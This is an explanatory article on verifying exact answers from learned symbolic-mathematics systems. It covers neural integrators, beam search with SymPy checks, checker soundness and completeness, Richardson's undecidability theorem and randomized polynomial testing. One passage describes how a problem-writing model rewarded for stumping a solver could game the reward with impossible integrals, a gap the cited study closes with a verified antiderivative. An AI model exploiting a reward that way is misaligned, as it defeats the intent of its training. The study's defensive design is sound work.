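# Checking the Exact Answers of Learned Systems: Symbolic Checks, Certificates and the Limits of Confidence Intervals

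## Exact answers from systems that are only mostly right

Symbolic mathematics works on formulas instead of decimal numbers, for example to factor a polynomial or solve an equation for an unknown function. Since the late 1960s, people have used computer algebra systems for much of this work. These programs, such as Mathematica, Maple and the free SymPy, rewrite formulas according to mathematical rules. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to do the same job. A neural network starts without such rules. Training adjusts its millions of numerical parameters until its outputs match many solved examples, and its answers to new problems are then mostly, but not always, right.

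Each answer is either right or wrong. Integrating a function f means finding an antiderivative, a function F whose derivative is f. One antiderivative of 17cos(83x) is (17/83)sin(83x), because the derivative of sin(83x) is 83cos(83x) and the 83s cancel. Adding a constant to F gives another antiderivative, since the derivative of a constant is zero. A differential equation relates an unknown function y to its derivatives. For example, y = c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ solves y″ − y = 0 for any constants c₁ and c₂.

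Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, gave 17cos(83x) to a network trained to integrate, and it returned (1/17)sin(83x). One line of calculus is enough to reject that answer, because its derivative is (83/17)cos(83x) rather than 17cos(83x). The same network correctly integrated 30cos(39x) as (10/13)sin(39x), reducing the fraction 30/39.

### Mathematics as translation

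Many people once thought neural networks could not solve these problems. Facebook AI (2020), the laboratory that built the network in this example, explained in its announcement that solving equations takes precision, while neural networks succeed by approximation, as when one recognizes a dog in a pattern of pixels. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, got around this by treating mathematics as a language. They posed integration as machine translation, with the problem as a sentence in one language and the solution as its translation in another.

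The translation starts by turning the formula into a tree. For 17cos(83x), a multiplication sign sits at the top, with 17 and a cosine below it. Below the cosine is a second multiplication sign, and below that are 83 and x. The tree settles the order of operations, so it needs no parentheses. Writing each item before the items below it, from left to right, then turns the tree into a sequence:

× 17 cos × 83 x

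Mathematicians call this prefix notation, and each tree corresponds to exactly one sequence. Lample and Charton also split whole numbers into a sign and digits, so the network receives 17 as three symbols. It has to learn from examples how those three symbols together behave as a number.

The network is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies today's language models. *CALT* (2025), a paper on a software library for training transformers on algebra, describes it as a function from finite strings of symbols to finite strings of symbols. It produces its output one symbol at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every symbol in its vocabulary, given the problem x and the symbols it has already written. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps:

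p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

The correct answer to the example is the sequence × ÷ 17 83 sin × 83 x. After the first two symbols, the network must produce the fraction's numerator, 17. If it writes 1 instead, it computes every later symbol from a sequence that contains that mistake.

Training raises the probability of the reference answers, but no step in it differentiates an output to check that it solves the problem. The network produces wrong answers the same way it produces right ones, and they look just as much like formulas. Lample and Charton made clear that they relied on SymPy, an outside program, rather than the network to establish that a solution was valid.

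### Three meanings of "approximately correct"

People often call such systems approximately correct, which can mean that the system is right on most inputs, that its answer is numerically close on each input, or that its formula is nearly the right one. A system can fit one of these descriptions but not the others.

A system's accuracy describes its performance over a set of problems. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of seven language models, with between 4 and 27 billion parameters, on 1,000 integrals with random coefficients. The answers were checked symbolically, and the models got 93.7% to 99.9% of them right. With six integrals in each prompt instead of one, the range fell to between 86.7% and 99.2%, so accuracy depends on how many integrals are in the prompt as well as on the model.

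A learned system's accuracy depends heavily on which problems it is tested on. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite a network called SATNet that solves 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles when 31 to 42 digits are already filled in, but only 3.2% when 17 to 34 are. They also point out that accuracy is an average over many problems, while a user needs to know about one answer. Even if a system is 99.9% accurate, the user can't tell from that figure whether a particular answer is wrong.

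A formula can be numerically close to the right one, meaning that it produces nearly the same values, without being exact. In *Func-JEPA*, Moreno Arcas (2026) built a learned integrator whose answers were more often close than exact. On 300 test problems, SymPy confirmed an exact antiderivative for 91.7%, while the returned formula, confirmed or not, gave the definite integral from −π to π to within 1% for 99.3%. The gap was much wider on standard benchmarks from outside the system's training data. In a set of problems built with integration by parts, 76.0% of the answers had a derivative within 1% of the integrand, but only 19.5% were exact. Moreno Arcas therefore calls the system an approximate integrator on these benchmarks.

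An approximate answer is good enough for some purposes, and it is the best available for some functions. For example, e^(−x²) has no elementary antiderivative. Moreno Arcas tried the system on 12 such functions, and for 7 it found a five-term formula whose derivative was within 1% of the target.

How close a wrong answer is to the correct one also depends on what one measures. For the integral of 17cos(83x), the wrong answer (1/17)sin(83x) differs from the correct answer (17/83)sin(83x) by at most 0.146 at any point, because a sine always lies between −1 and 1. A test with a tolerance of 0.15 would therefore pass the wrong formula everywhere, although the derivatives of the two formulas differ by as much as 12.1. A test that used only the definite integral from −π to π would find no error at all, because both formulas give exactly zero.

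The remaining sense concerns the formula as written. The formula (1/17)sin(83x) has the right function, the right number inside it, and a fraction in front where one belongs. If each whole number counts as one symbol, six of its eight symbols are correct. A teacher might well give partial credit, but someone who uses the formula in a further calculation gets values that are too small by a factor of about 3.5.

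Learned systems often make this kind of error. In one of Moreno Arcas's experiments, a network computed derivatives within its internal representation, and a second component turned the results back into formulas. The formula had the right shape for 74.8% of the functions but exactly the right constants for only 6.8%. For the derivative of one logistic function, the system wrote the constant 189 instead of 171. Kong and colleagues describe the same problem in Sudoku, where networks fill in grids that are "almost correct" but still break a rule.

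A formula that looks nearly right can be numerically far off. A formula can also be numerically close without having the right form. For example, a long enough polynomial matches sin(83x) to many decimal places over a limited range, without containing a sine.

### Checkers, soundness and completeness

A checker, or verifier, is a procedure separate from the model that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Accepting a wrong answer is a false positive, and rejecting a right one is a false negative. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on training models to write provably correct programs, calls a checker sound if every answer it accepts for a given problem is right (no false positives) and complete if it accepts every right answer (no false negatives).

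Three possible checkers for the integral of 17cos(83x) make the difference clear:

- One checker compares the answer, symbol by symbol, with the stored solution (17/83)sin(83x). It is sound. It is far from complete, since it rejects 17sin(83x)/83 and (17/83)sin(83x) + 5, which are also antiderivatives.
- Another compares definite integrals from −π to π. It is complete, because every antiderivative gives the right value of zero. It is unsound, because (1/17)sin(83x) also gives zero.
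- A checker that differentiates the answer and compares the result with 17cos(83x) rejects the wrong formula and accepts all the right ones, provided that it can always tell whether two expressions are the same function.

Soundness and completeness both have looser versions. Computer scientists still call a checker that makes random choices sound if it accepts a wrong answer only with some small stated probability. Completeness often requires only that every right answer can be presented in some way that the checker accepts, so a checker may reject a bare answer but accept the same answer with a proof attached. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses this version of completeness for a setting in which one language model, the prover, defends a claim and another, the verifier, judges it. An honest prover that knows a claim is true must be able to convince the verifier. The paper also notes that a language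 model verifier can fail at both soundness and completeness when the subject is near the limit of its competence, by missing flaws in bad arguments or rejecting good ones.

Logicians use "sound" and "complete" in a different sense, and *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns readers not to confuse the two uses. In logic, a deductive system is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true.

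### Why checking can cost less than finding

Differentiation has a fixed rule for each operation, and a program can apply these rules from the top of the expression tree to the bottom. Lample and Charton describe it as always possible and extremely fast, even for very large expressions. Integration has no such set of rules, and students learn a handful of methods that may not work on a given problem. The Risch algorithm, the general procedure behind modern software, takes more than 100 pages to describe in full, and no mathematical software implemented all of it when Lample and Charton wrote their paper.

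Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* collects other tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Sudoku is the standard example, since solving a puzzle means trying many candidates, while anyone can check a finished grid. Kong and colleagues write that checking an n-by-n grid takes a number of steps proportional to n², while finding a solution may take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the grid.

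In principle, anyone who has a checker can also find a solution by proposing candidates and testing them one after another. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes from this that finding a solution is harder than checking one only because of the computation the search takes, and that whether such a search can in general be avoided is the P versus NP question of complexity theory.

Searching for an integral without guidance is impractical. Suppose a program were given the exact tree shape of (17/83)sin(83x) and only had to fill in the symbols. With the four arithmetic operations and fifteen functions that Lample and Charton used, and with x or a whole number up to 100 at the end of each branch, there are about 100 billion ways to fill in the tree. A trained network cuts the search down to a few candidates, and a program can quickly differentiate them all.

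Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argues that mistakes in an AI system's solution are tolerable if checking the solution is far easier than producing it. Cook finds the same attitude in differential equations courses, which present solution techniques without justifying them. The solution needs no such justification because a student can check it by substituting it into the equation. Cook quotes the mathematician George Pólya, who said, half in jest, that you solve a differential equation by looking at it until a solution occurs to you.

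The team that built the 2019 network used the same gap to make training data. They generated random functions and differentiated them to get integration problems with known answers. Facebook AI reported that the full training set, which also included differential equations, had roughly 100 million pairs of problems and solutions.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Some answers are easy to check only in part. If a model proposes 6 as the greatest common divisor of 24 and 36, two divisions show that 6 divides both numbers, but not that it is the greatest number that does; 12 also divides both. A claim that a function has no elementary antiderivative is even harder to check, because there is no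 formula to differentiate.

Some checks give evidence about a single answer. One can substitute the answer into the problem and test whether two expressions are equal, examine a certificate or formal proof that comes with it, or compute a bound on its numerical error. Accuracy on a test set describes a whole class of answers, and the model's confidence helps only if the model has tended to be right when it was confident. Many checked answers together may also reveal something about the model that produced them, which is a separate question from whether each answer is right.

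## Checking by differentiating and substituting back

Lample and Charton tested their network's answers by putting them back into the problem. Later systems have kept this test but changed details such as how many answers a model may try and whether it can try again after a failure.

### Making problems from their answers

To make training data, Lample and Charton generated random formulas with up to 15 operations, using x, the whole numbers from −5 to 5 except zero, basic arithmetic and 15 functions such as the sine and the logarithm. They turned these formulas into integration problems in three ways:

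- Forward generation treats the random formula as the problem. SymPy tries to integrate it, and the program discards the formula if SymPy fails. This gave 20 million pairs of problems and answers, but only for problems that existing software could already solve.
- Backward generation treats the random formula as the answer and its derivative as the problem. This gave 40 million pairs, but it rarely gives simple problems with long answers. The antiderivative of x³ sin(x) is −x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x), and a random generator is very unlikely to produce exactly that formula.
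- Generation by parts starts from two random formulas F and G, with derivatives f and g. The rule for integration by parts is ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG. If the collection already holds the integral of fG, the rule gives the integral of Fg at no extra cost. This gave another 20 million pairs.

Backward problems average 70 symbols and their answers average 21, while forward problems average 19 symbols and their answers average 50. A network trained on only one kind does poorly on the other.

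Differential equations also came from their solutions. Take the function y = x log(c/x), where c can be any positive constant and x is positive. Solving for c gives c = x·e^(y/x). Since c does not change as x changes, the derivative of the right-hand side must be zero:

e^(y/x) · (1 + y′ − y/x) = 0

An exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be zero. Multiplying the bracket by x gives xy′ − y + x = 0, a differential equation whose solution the program already has. To produce a second-order equation, which involves y″, the program starts from a function with two constants and removes them one at a time. It could solve for the last constant only about half the time, and it skipped the other cases.

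### Up to 50 candidates for each problem

The network is a fairly small transformer with six layers, and larger versions did no better. The simplest way to get an answer from it is to take the most probable symbol at each step. Beam search keeps several partial answers instead of one. With a beam width of 50, the program repeatedly extends each of its 50 partial answers by every possible symbol and keeps the 50 most probable results, until it has 50 complete candidates.

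Lample and Charton then had to decide which candidates were right. Suppose the problem is xy′ − y + x = 0 and the stored solution is x log(c/x). The network may return x log(c) − x log(x). This is the same function written differently, and SymPy can confirm that. But the network may also return cx − x log(x). For the same c, this formula differs from the stored one by x(c − log c), and c − log c is never less than 1, so a direct comparison always fails. The check therefore puts the candidate into the equation:

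y = cx − x log(x)

y′ = c − log(x) − 1

xy′ − y + x = (cx − x log(x) − x) − (cx − x log(x)) + x = 0

All the terms cancel, so the candidate is a solution for every value of c. It describes the same family of functions as the stored answer, with log(c) renamed c. A wrong candidate leaves a nonzero remainder. For example, cx + x log(x), which has a plus sign where the correct candidate has a minus, would make the left-hand side 2x.

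For an integral, the check differentiates the candidate and compares the result with the original function. One integral that the network solved, and that Mathematica and Matlab did not, was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1)

The network's answer was arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). Its derivative has the same numerator as the original expression, but the part under the root is written as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)². Multiplying out the square shows that the parts under the root are also equal. Here the check takes a few lines of algebra, but no program can decide for every pair of formulas whether they are equal.

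A checker can be much weaker than the system it checks. SymPy could integrate only 30% of the backward test problems, but to check the network's answers it just had to differentiate them and simplify the result.

On 5,000 problems that the network had not seen in training, the percentage solved depended on the beam width:

| Problem type | Width 1 | Width 10 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration, forward | 93.6 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
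| Integration, backward | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Integration, by parts | 96.8 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| First-order equations | 77.6 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
| Second-order equations | 43.0 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Lample and Charton counted a problem as solved if any candidate passed the check, so the figures for wider beams measure the network and the checker together. For second-order equations, the network's single answer was right 43.0% of the time. A beam of 50 candidates included a right answer in about 1,900 more of the 5,000 cases, but someone without a checker would not have known which candidate it was.

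Trying more candidates also gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong one. Suppose it accepted one wrong candidate in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent. For a problem where all 50 candidates were wrong, it would accept at least one about 5% of the time.

A search can find and verify antiderivatives without a network. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, Desmond (2026) listed every formula up to a given size, differentiated each one, and looked up integrals in the resulting table. The method found antiderivatives for three functions that six computer algebra programs failed to integrate. But for one set of operations, there were 56 million candidate formulas with up to nine symbols, and removing the duplicates took several days on tens of processor cores. A trained network needs to propose only a few dozen candidates per problem.

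### The comparison with commercial software

Lample and Charton also compared the network with three commercial programs on a smaller set of 500 problems of each type. The table shows the percentage each solved. They did not report results for Maple or Matlab on differential equations.

| System | Integration, backward | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, 30-second limit | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
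| Maple | 67.4 | – | – |
| Matlab | 65.2 | – | – |
| Network, width 1 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| Network, width 10 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 73.2 |
| Network, width 50 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

The time limit made little difference to the integration result. With three minutes per problem, Mathematica solved 84.6%. Solving every problem that still timed out would have raised this only to 86.2%.

On integrals, the network beat Mathematica with its first answer. On second-order equations, it was well behind Mathematica with one answer and well ahead with 50, so its lead there came from searching and checking. All of the integrals came from backward generation, and Davis (2019) argued in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* that this favoured the network.

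The network typically found a solution in less than a second. Bruno Buchberger, a pioneer of computer algebra, argues that speed comparisons should include the time spent checking. In an abstract in the conference volume *SCML-2026* (Buchberger, Charton and colleagues, 2026), he notes that for some algebra problems, checking a learned system's result may take as long as computing it with a proven algorithm. Integrals are quick to check because differentiation is fast, although the program may have to differentiate and simplify 50 candidates.

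### Problems that have no answer

Davis also objected that the network always produces an answer, even when there isn't one. The function 2x·e^(x²) has the antiderivative e^(x²). But e^(x²) itself has no elementary antiderivative, meaning none built from the usual arithmetic operations, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. The network can only produce formulas of this kind, so any answer it returns for e^(x²) will be wrong.

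Such functions are common. In a collection of roughly 900,000 formulas with up to nine symbols, built from arithmetic, powers, sines and cosines, Desmond found that 3.7% have a derivative that is also in the collection. Several formulas can have the same derivative, so at most 3.7% of the collection can have an antiderivative within it. Some of the others may have a longer antiderivative, or one that uses other functions.

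Davis imagined a test of random, very complicated functions. The network would give a wrong answer for nearly all of them, while Mathematica would presumably return no answer or run out of time. If a wrong answer is worse than none, Mathematica would do much better.

This objection applies only to the network without the check. With the check, the system can return only candidates that pass and otherwise report that it found nothing. Davis considered this solution and pointed out that it needs a powerful program for simplifying formulas, because the derivative of a wrong answer may be very complicated. But if the system rejects a candidate whenever it can't show that the two formulas are equal, a weak simplifier will make it reject some right answers without making it accept wrong ones.

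When such a system returns no answer, we learn little about the problem. The integrand may have no elementary antiderivative, the network may have failed to propose one, or the checker may have failed to recognize a correct one. Conventional software can sometimes do better, since the Risch algorithm can in principle prove that no elementary antiderivative exists.

*Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions in Mixed Towers* (2026) reports results on 50 integrals that Kevin Charlwood published in 2008 as hard cases for software. A new conventional method, which runs in SymPy, solved 49 of them in 68 seconds and confirmed each answer by differentiating it. FriCAS, a free program with an unusually complete version of the Risch algorithm, also solved 49 and left the other, which has no elementary antiderivative, unevaluated.

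If a language model is rewarded for writing training problems that another model fails to solve, it can earn the reward with impossible ones. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write difficult integrals for another to solve. To rule out impossible integrals, they required the first model to supply an antiderivative F with each function f, and used SymPy to check whether F′ = f. The reward was 1 minus the second model's accuracy if the pair passed, and zero if it did not.

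One problem the model wrote was to integrate (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x², which is hard to recognize as the derivative of −sin(ln|x|)/x. After three rounds of training, the 4-billion-parameter solver solved 51.0% of a set of competition-level integrals on the first attempt, up from 28.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score to 38.8%. R-Zero, a similar method without this check, reached 30.5% after three rounds.

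### Several models, and second attempts

The candidates can come from different networks. In *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021) trained eight networks on the same integrals. The networks differed in design, in how they split formulas into units, and in the order in which they read the symbols. Mathematica differentiated all eight answers, and the combined system kept one whose derivative matched the integrand.

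On 2,425 test functions, the best single network failed on 29 (98.80% correct) and the combined system failed on 5 (99.79%). The combination helped because the networks failed on different problems. Mathematica, with up to 12 hours for each integral, reached 98.30%. The test covered a narrow range of problems, since every answer was a product of at most five factors from a short list that included x, sin(x) and log(x).

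In these systems, the checker only chooses among answers. A newer system also uses the result of the check to get better ones. Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), in *Generate, Verify, Refine*, combine a general-purpose language model with a computer algebra system. The team comes from the Technion in Israel and the RISC institute in Austria. Their system works in three stages:

1. The language model proposes an answer, and the computer algebra system differentiates it and compares the result with the problem. If this is inconclusive, the system compares the two numerically at high precision.
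2. If the answer fails, the language model learns that it was wrong and tries again.
3. If the new attempts also fail, the model proposes a way to rewrite the problem, such as a substitution. The computer algebra system checks that the rewritten problem is equivalent to the original, and the model then tries to solve it.

One example is the integral of x⁷ cos(x⁴). The model first answered ¼x⁴ sin(x⁴). Its derivative is x⁷ cos(x⁴) + x³ sin(x⁴), which has an extra term. On the second attempt, the model added ¼cos(x⁴), whose derivative, −x³ sin(x⁴), cancels the extra term.

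The system also handles definite integrals, where the answer is a number and can't be checked by differentiating. For the integral of x² log(1 + x) from 0 to 1, the model first gave ⅓ log(2) − 5/9, or about −0.325. A numerical estimate of the integral is 0.184, so the system rejected the answer. The corrected answer, ⅔ log(2) − 5/18, matches the estimate. Agreement to many digits is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the formula is exact.

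Rewriting a problem can help when repeated attempts to solve it fail. The model failed to evaluate the integral of 1/(√x · (1 + √(x(2 − x)))^(3/2)) from 0 to 2, even after feedback. The system then substituted x = 2 sin²θ and checked that the substitution was valid. With the integral in this new form, the model found the correct value, √2.

The team tested the method on 400 difficult integrals from existing benchmarks. Their abstract in *SCML-2026* gives the approximate percentage that each model failed to solve:

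| Model | First attempt | After feedback | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 44 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60 | 50 | 46 |

Most of the improvement came from feedback, and rewriting helped only the two models that still failed most often. The figures for the strongest model involve very few problems (2% of 400 is eight integrals), and the team estimates the error in these percentages at about one percentage point. The same check determines both when to stop and which integrals count as solved, so any wrong answer that passes it inflates the results.

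By July 2026 the team had extended the test to about 1,500 integrals and newer models. Belyy and colleagues report that the best models now solve most problems directly, but that feedback and rewriting still add some solutions. They estimate that a direct attempt with GPT 5.5 Pro costs about $56 per 100 integrals, while running every stage costs $170. For DeepSeek V4, the cost rises from $1.74 to $10.79.

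### Allowing only valid steps

A system can make sure that every step toward an answer is correct instead of checking the finished answer. In *AlphaIntegrator*, Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024) trained a small transformer, with 10 million parameters, to choose the steps, which a separate program carries out. The transformer picks a part of the formula, one of 45 rules, and any details the rule needs, such as which substitution to make. The program applies the rule if it is valid there and otherwise leaves the formula unchanged.

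For example, the transformer may suggest the substitution y = log(x) for the integral of x(4x + log(x) − 2). The program then rewrites the problem as the integral of (y + 4e^y − 2)·e^(2y) with respect to y. The search continues until no integral sign is left. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another of the transformer's suggestions.

The transformer learned from 42.5 million steps, most of which came from SymPy's step-by-step integrator. On 10,000 new problems, AlphaIntegrator solved 87.3% with a limit of 10 seconds per problem, while SymPy's integrator solved 83.3% with a limit of 120 seconds. AlphaIntegrator also needed about half as many search steps, 12.9 on average against 25.6. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, solved 65.5% of a sample of 1,000. Ünsal and colleagues found that it usually chose the right method but made sign and arithmetic errors.

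AlphaIntegrator leaves the arithmetic to the program, which helps with problems like the integral of 17cos(83x). In a test on other functions of the form k₁cos(k₂x), with coefficients up to 50, none of the 2019 network's ten best candidates was correct in 20.7% of cases. A checker can reject all ten, but it can't supply a correct answer. AlphaIntegrator failed on none of these problems. Its advantage was much smaller for tangents, where it failed on 14.1% and the older network on 17.4%.

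When AlphaIntegrator fails, it gives no answer rather than a wrong one, provided that its rules are correct. The power rule turns xⁿ into xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), but this doesn't work for n = −1, so the program needs a separate rule for 1/x. A mistake in a condition like n ≠ −1 could lead to a wrong answer, which differentiating the final result would help catch. Ünsal and colleagues note that their approach could also work for other step-by-step calculations, including ones whose results can't be checked.

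### Missing solutions and initial conditions

Substitution can show that a proposed solution is right, but not that it is the only one. For the equation x³ = 4x, substituting 2 and −2 confirms that both are solutions but doesn't reveal that 0 is one too. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this a "completeness blind spot". Here completeness means having found every solution, rather than a checker's ability to accept every right answer. Yin points out that testing more candidates, or testing them more carefully, can't show that the list of solutions is complete. That requires a mathematical fact about the problem. In this example, an equation of degree three has at most three solutions, so 0, 2 and −2 are all of them.

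Differential equations usually have infinitely many solutions, which makes it easier to overlook that a function can pass the substitution test without being the general solution. For example, −x log(x) passes for xy′ − y + x = 0, but it is only one member of the family cx − x log(x). Even y = 0 passes for y″ − y = 0. The same function passes for two of the three problems that Lample and Charton gave as examples where their network succeeded and Mathematica and Matlab did not. Their network is unlikely to give such an answer, because the solutions it learned from contain the constants, but the substitution test they describe would accept it.

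An answer can include an arbitrary constant and still miss a solution. The equation (y′)² = 4y has the solution y = (x + c)² for every c, but it also has the solution y = 0, which no value of c gives. But for y″ − y = 0, a standard theorem shows that c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ covers every solution.

In applications, people often need the one solution that has a given starting value. This requirement, called an initial condition, needs its own check. Suppose that y must equal 2 when x = 1. The function 3x − x log(x) satisfies xy′ − y + x = 0, but its value at x = 1 is 3. The general solution cx − x log(x) equals c at x = 1, so the right answer is 2x − x log(x). For this equation, only one solution on the positive numbers has the required value at x = 1, so an answer that passes both checks is that solution.

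A similar problem can occur with definite integrals. One antiderivative of 1/(2 + cos(x)) is (2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3), and differentiating it gives the original function wherever the formula is defined. But the formula jumps at x = π. Its value is zero at both 0 and 2π, so subtracting gives zero for the integral between them. The integral can't be zero, because the function is positive everywhere, and its correct value is 2π/√3, or about 3.63. To use an antiderivative this way, one also has to check that it has no jumps between the endpoints.

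## When the equality test cannot decide

Checking an antiderivative takes two steps. A program differentiates the proposed answer, which is routine, and then has to decide whether the result is the same function as the original. Davis describes the second step as hard in principle but often fairly straightforward in practice. One of his examples is the integral of

sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x))

The squares of the sine and cosine of any number add up to 1, so this integrand equals 1 and x is an antiderivative. A checker that includes this identity can confirm the answer immediately. But there are endless other ways to disguise a simple function, and no program can recognize all of them.

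### Richardson's theorem

The mathematician Daniel Richardson proved this limit in *Some undecidable problems involving elementary functions of a real variable* (1968). His theorem covers formulas built from rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2, a variable x, the exponential function, the sine and the absolute value by adding, subtracting, multiplying and putting one formula inside another. No program can correctly determine for every such formula whether it is zero for all x. The same limit applies to testing whether two formulas f and g are equal, because they are equal exactly when f − g is zero everywhere.

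Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. A program may still settle many cases, but one that never gives a wrong answer must leave some formulas unanswered, however long it runs.

Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches a modern proof. It starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. The next step is to turn each equation into a function that takes negative values only if the equation has an integer solution. For x² − 2 = 0, one such function is

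L(x) = −2 + 4(x² − 2)² + 100 sin²(πx)

The last term is zero when x is an integer. At those points x² − 2 is a nonzero integer, so the middle term is at least 4 and L is at least 2. The middle term is zero at √2, but √2 is not an integer, and the last term there is about 93. L is greater than 1 for every x. If we replace x² − 2 with x² − 4, which is zero at x = 2, then L(2) = −2.

Suppose a program could always decide whether |L| and L are the same function. They are the same exactly when L is never negative, so the program would also determine whether the equation has an integer solution. The construction works for any polynomial equation, with a fast-growing factor in place of 100. The program would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is impossible.

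Equations with several unknowns give functions of several variables. The proof reduces these to functions of a single variable x by replacing the variables with x sin(x), x sin(x³) and so on. As x varies, these expressions together come arbitrarily close to every combination of values the variables can take.

Richardson's own proof came before Matiyasevich's and used an earlier result about equations with exponentials. That explains the logarithm of 2 in his list, since 2ˣ = e^(x ln 2). Laczkovich's *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions* (2003) showed that related problems remain undecidable without π.

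*Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (Corless, Norman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Richardson's theorem was somewhat controversial at the time because it included the absolute value. But any system that allows square roots also has the absolute value, since |f| = √(f²), and the 2019 network's formulas contained square roots.

Checking antiderivatives is no easier than testing equality in general. A formula F is an antiderivative of F′ + |L| − L exactly when |L| = L, and no program can always decide whether that holds.

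### Where equality is decidable

For narrower classes of formulas, a program can always decide whether two formulas are equal. To compare two polynomials, it multiplies them out and compares the coefficients. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that also decides inequalities between polynomials, so it can decide whether |f| = f when f is a polynomial. In Richardson's theorem, the sine makes equality undecidable because its zeros can be used to pick out the integers.

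Exponentials without sines are a borderline case. Poonen gives the example of e^(e^r) + e^s + t, where r, s and t are rational numbers. In 2012 no one knew whether a program could always tell when this sum is zero. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that a general procedure for real exponentials exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture rules out accidental equalities between such numbers.

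Constants like this one also matter for integration. The function e^(x²) has no elementary antiderivative, so c·e^(x²) has one only if c is zero. If c is the sum above, we can't tell whether an elementary antiderivative exists without knowing whether the sum is zero. The Risch algorithm avoids this problem by restricting which constants a formula may contain.

Richardson later described a test for whether a constant made from exponentials, logarithms and similar operations is zero. Chow explains in *What is a closed-form number?* that the test gives the correct answer whenever it stops, and considers the problem more or less solved in practice.

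### What simplifiers do instead

Computer algebra systems also have to work with formulas outside these classes. Corless and colleagues note that the systems must sometimes rely on heuristics, methods that often work but carry no guarantee. To compare f and g, a simplifier tries to reduce f − g to zero. It may multiply out products, combine fractions, or apply identities such as sin²(u) + cos²(u) = 1.

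Such a comparison has three possible outcomes:

- Equal: the simplifier reduces f − g to zero. This proves that the functions are equal, provided that every rule it used is valid.
- Unequal: the program finds a value of x at which f and g differ. For the wrong answer (1/17)sin(83x), x = 0 is enough, because the derivative there is 83/17, or about 4.9, while 17cos(83x) is 17.
- No verdict: the simplifier runs out of time, or stops at a formula that it can't reduce to zero, and the program finds no point where f and g differ.

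Many checkers don't distinguish between the last two outcomes. Welleck and colleagues used SymPy to simplify the difference between two functions and test whether the result was exactly zero. The test returns false if the functions differ, but also if they are equal and SymPy fails to reduce the difference to zero.

If two of Richardson's functions differ, a program could in principle detect this by computing both at more and more points, with more and more digits, until it found a point where they clearly differ. If the functions are equal, the search runs forever without proving it. So a checker with unlimited time could reject every wrong answer involving these functions, but it couldn't confirm every right one.

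An invalid simplification rule can also make a checker accept a wrong answer. The rule √(x²) = x holds only when x is zero or positive. A checker that applied it everywhere would accept x²/2 as an antiderivative of √(x²), even though the derivative of x²/2 is x, which has the wrong sign when x is negative.

### Testing polynomials at random points

A program can also compare two formulas by evaluating both at randomly chosen points. For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability of error. Atserias and Tzameret (2024), in *Feasibly Constructive Proof of Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, trace the lemma to Øystein Ore in 1922 and note that other mathematicians later rediscovered it.

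The lemma concerns the difference f between two polynomials. Suppose that f is not the zero polynomial, and let D be its degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. (The degree of x³y² is 5.) If a program picks each variable's value independently and at random from a set of N numbers, then

probability that f = 0 ≤ D/N

For one variable, this follows from school algebra. Each root r gives a factor x − r, so a polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, and at most D of the N values can make it zero.

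For two variables, we can write f as a polynomial in y whose coefficients are polynomials in x. Let yᵏ be the highest power of y and c(x) its coefficient, which has degree at most D − k. Suppose we choose x first and then y. The probability that c(x) is zero is at most (D − k)/N. If c(x) isn't zero, f is a polynomial of degree k in y, and the probability that the random y makes it zero is at most k/N. The probability that f(x, y) is zero is therefore at most the sum of these two bounds, D/N. *On zeros of a polynomial in a finite grid* (Bishnoi et al., 2015) extends this argument to any number of variables by adding one variable at a time.

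For example, the two sides of the false identity (x + y)² = x² + y² differ by 2xy, which has degree 2. If x and y are random digits from 0 to 9, the difference is zero whenever at least one of them is 0. This happens for 19 of the 100 possible pairs, just under the lemma's limit of 20.

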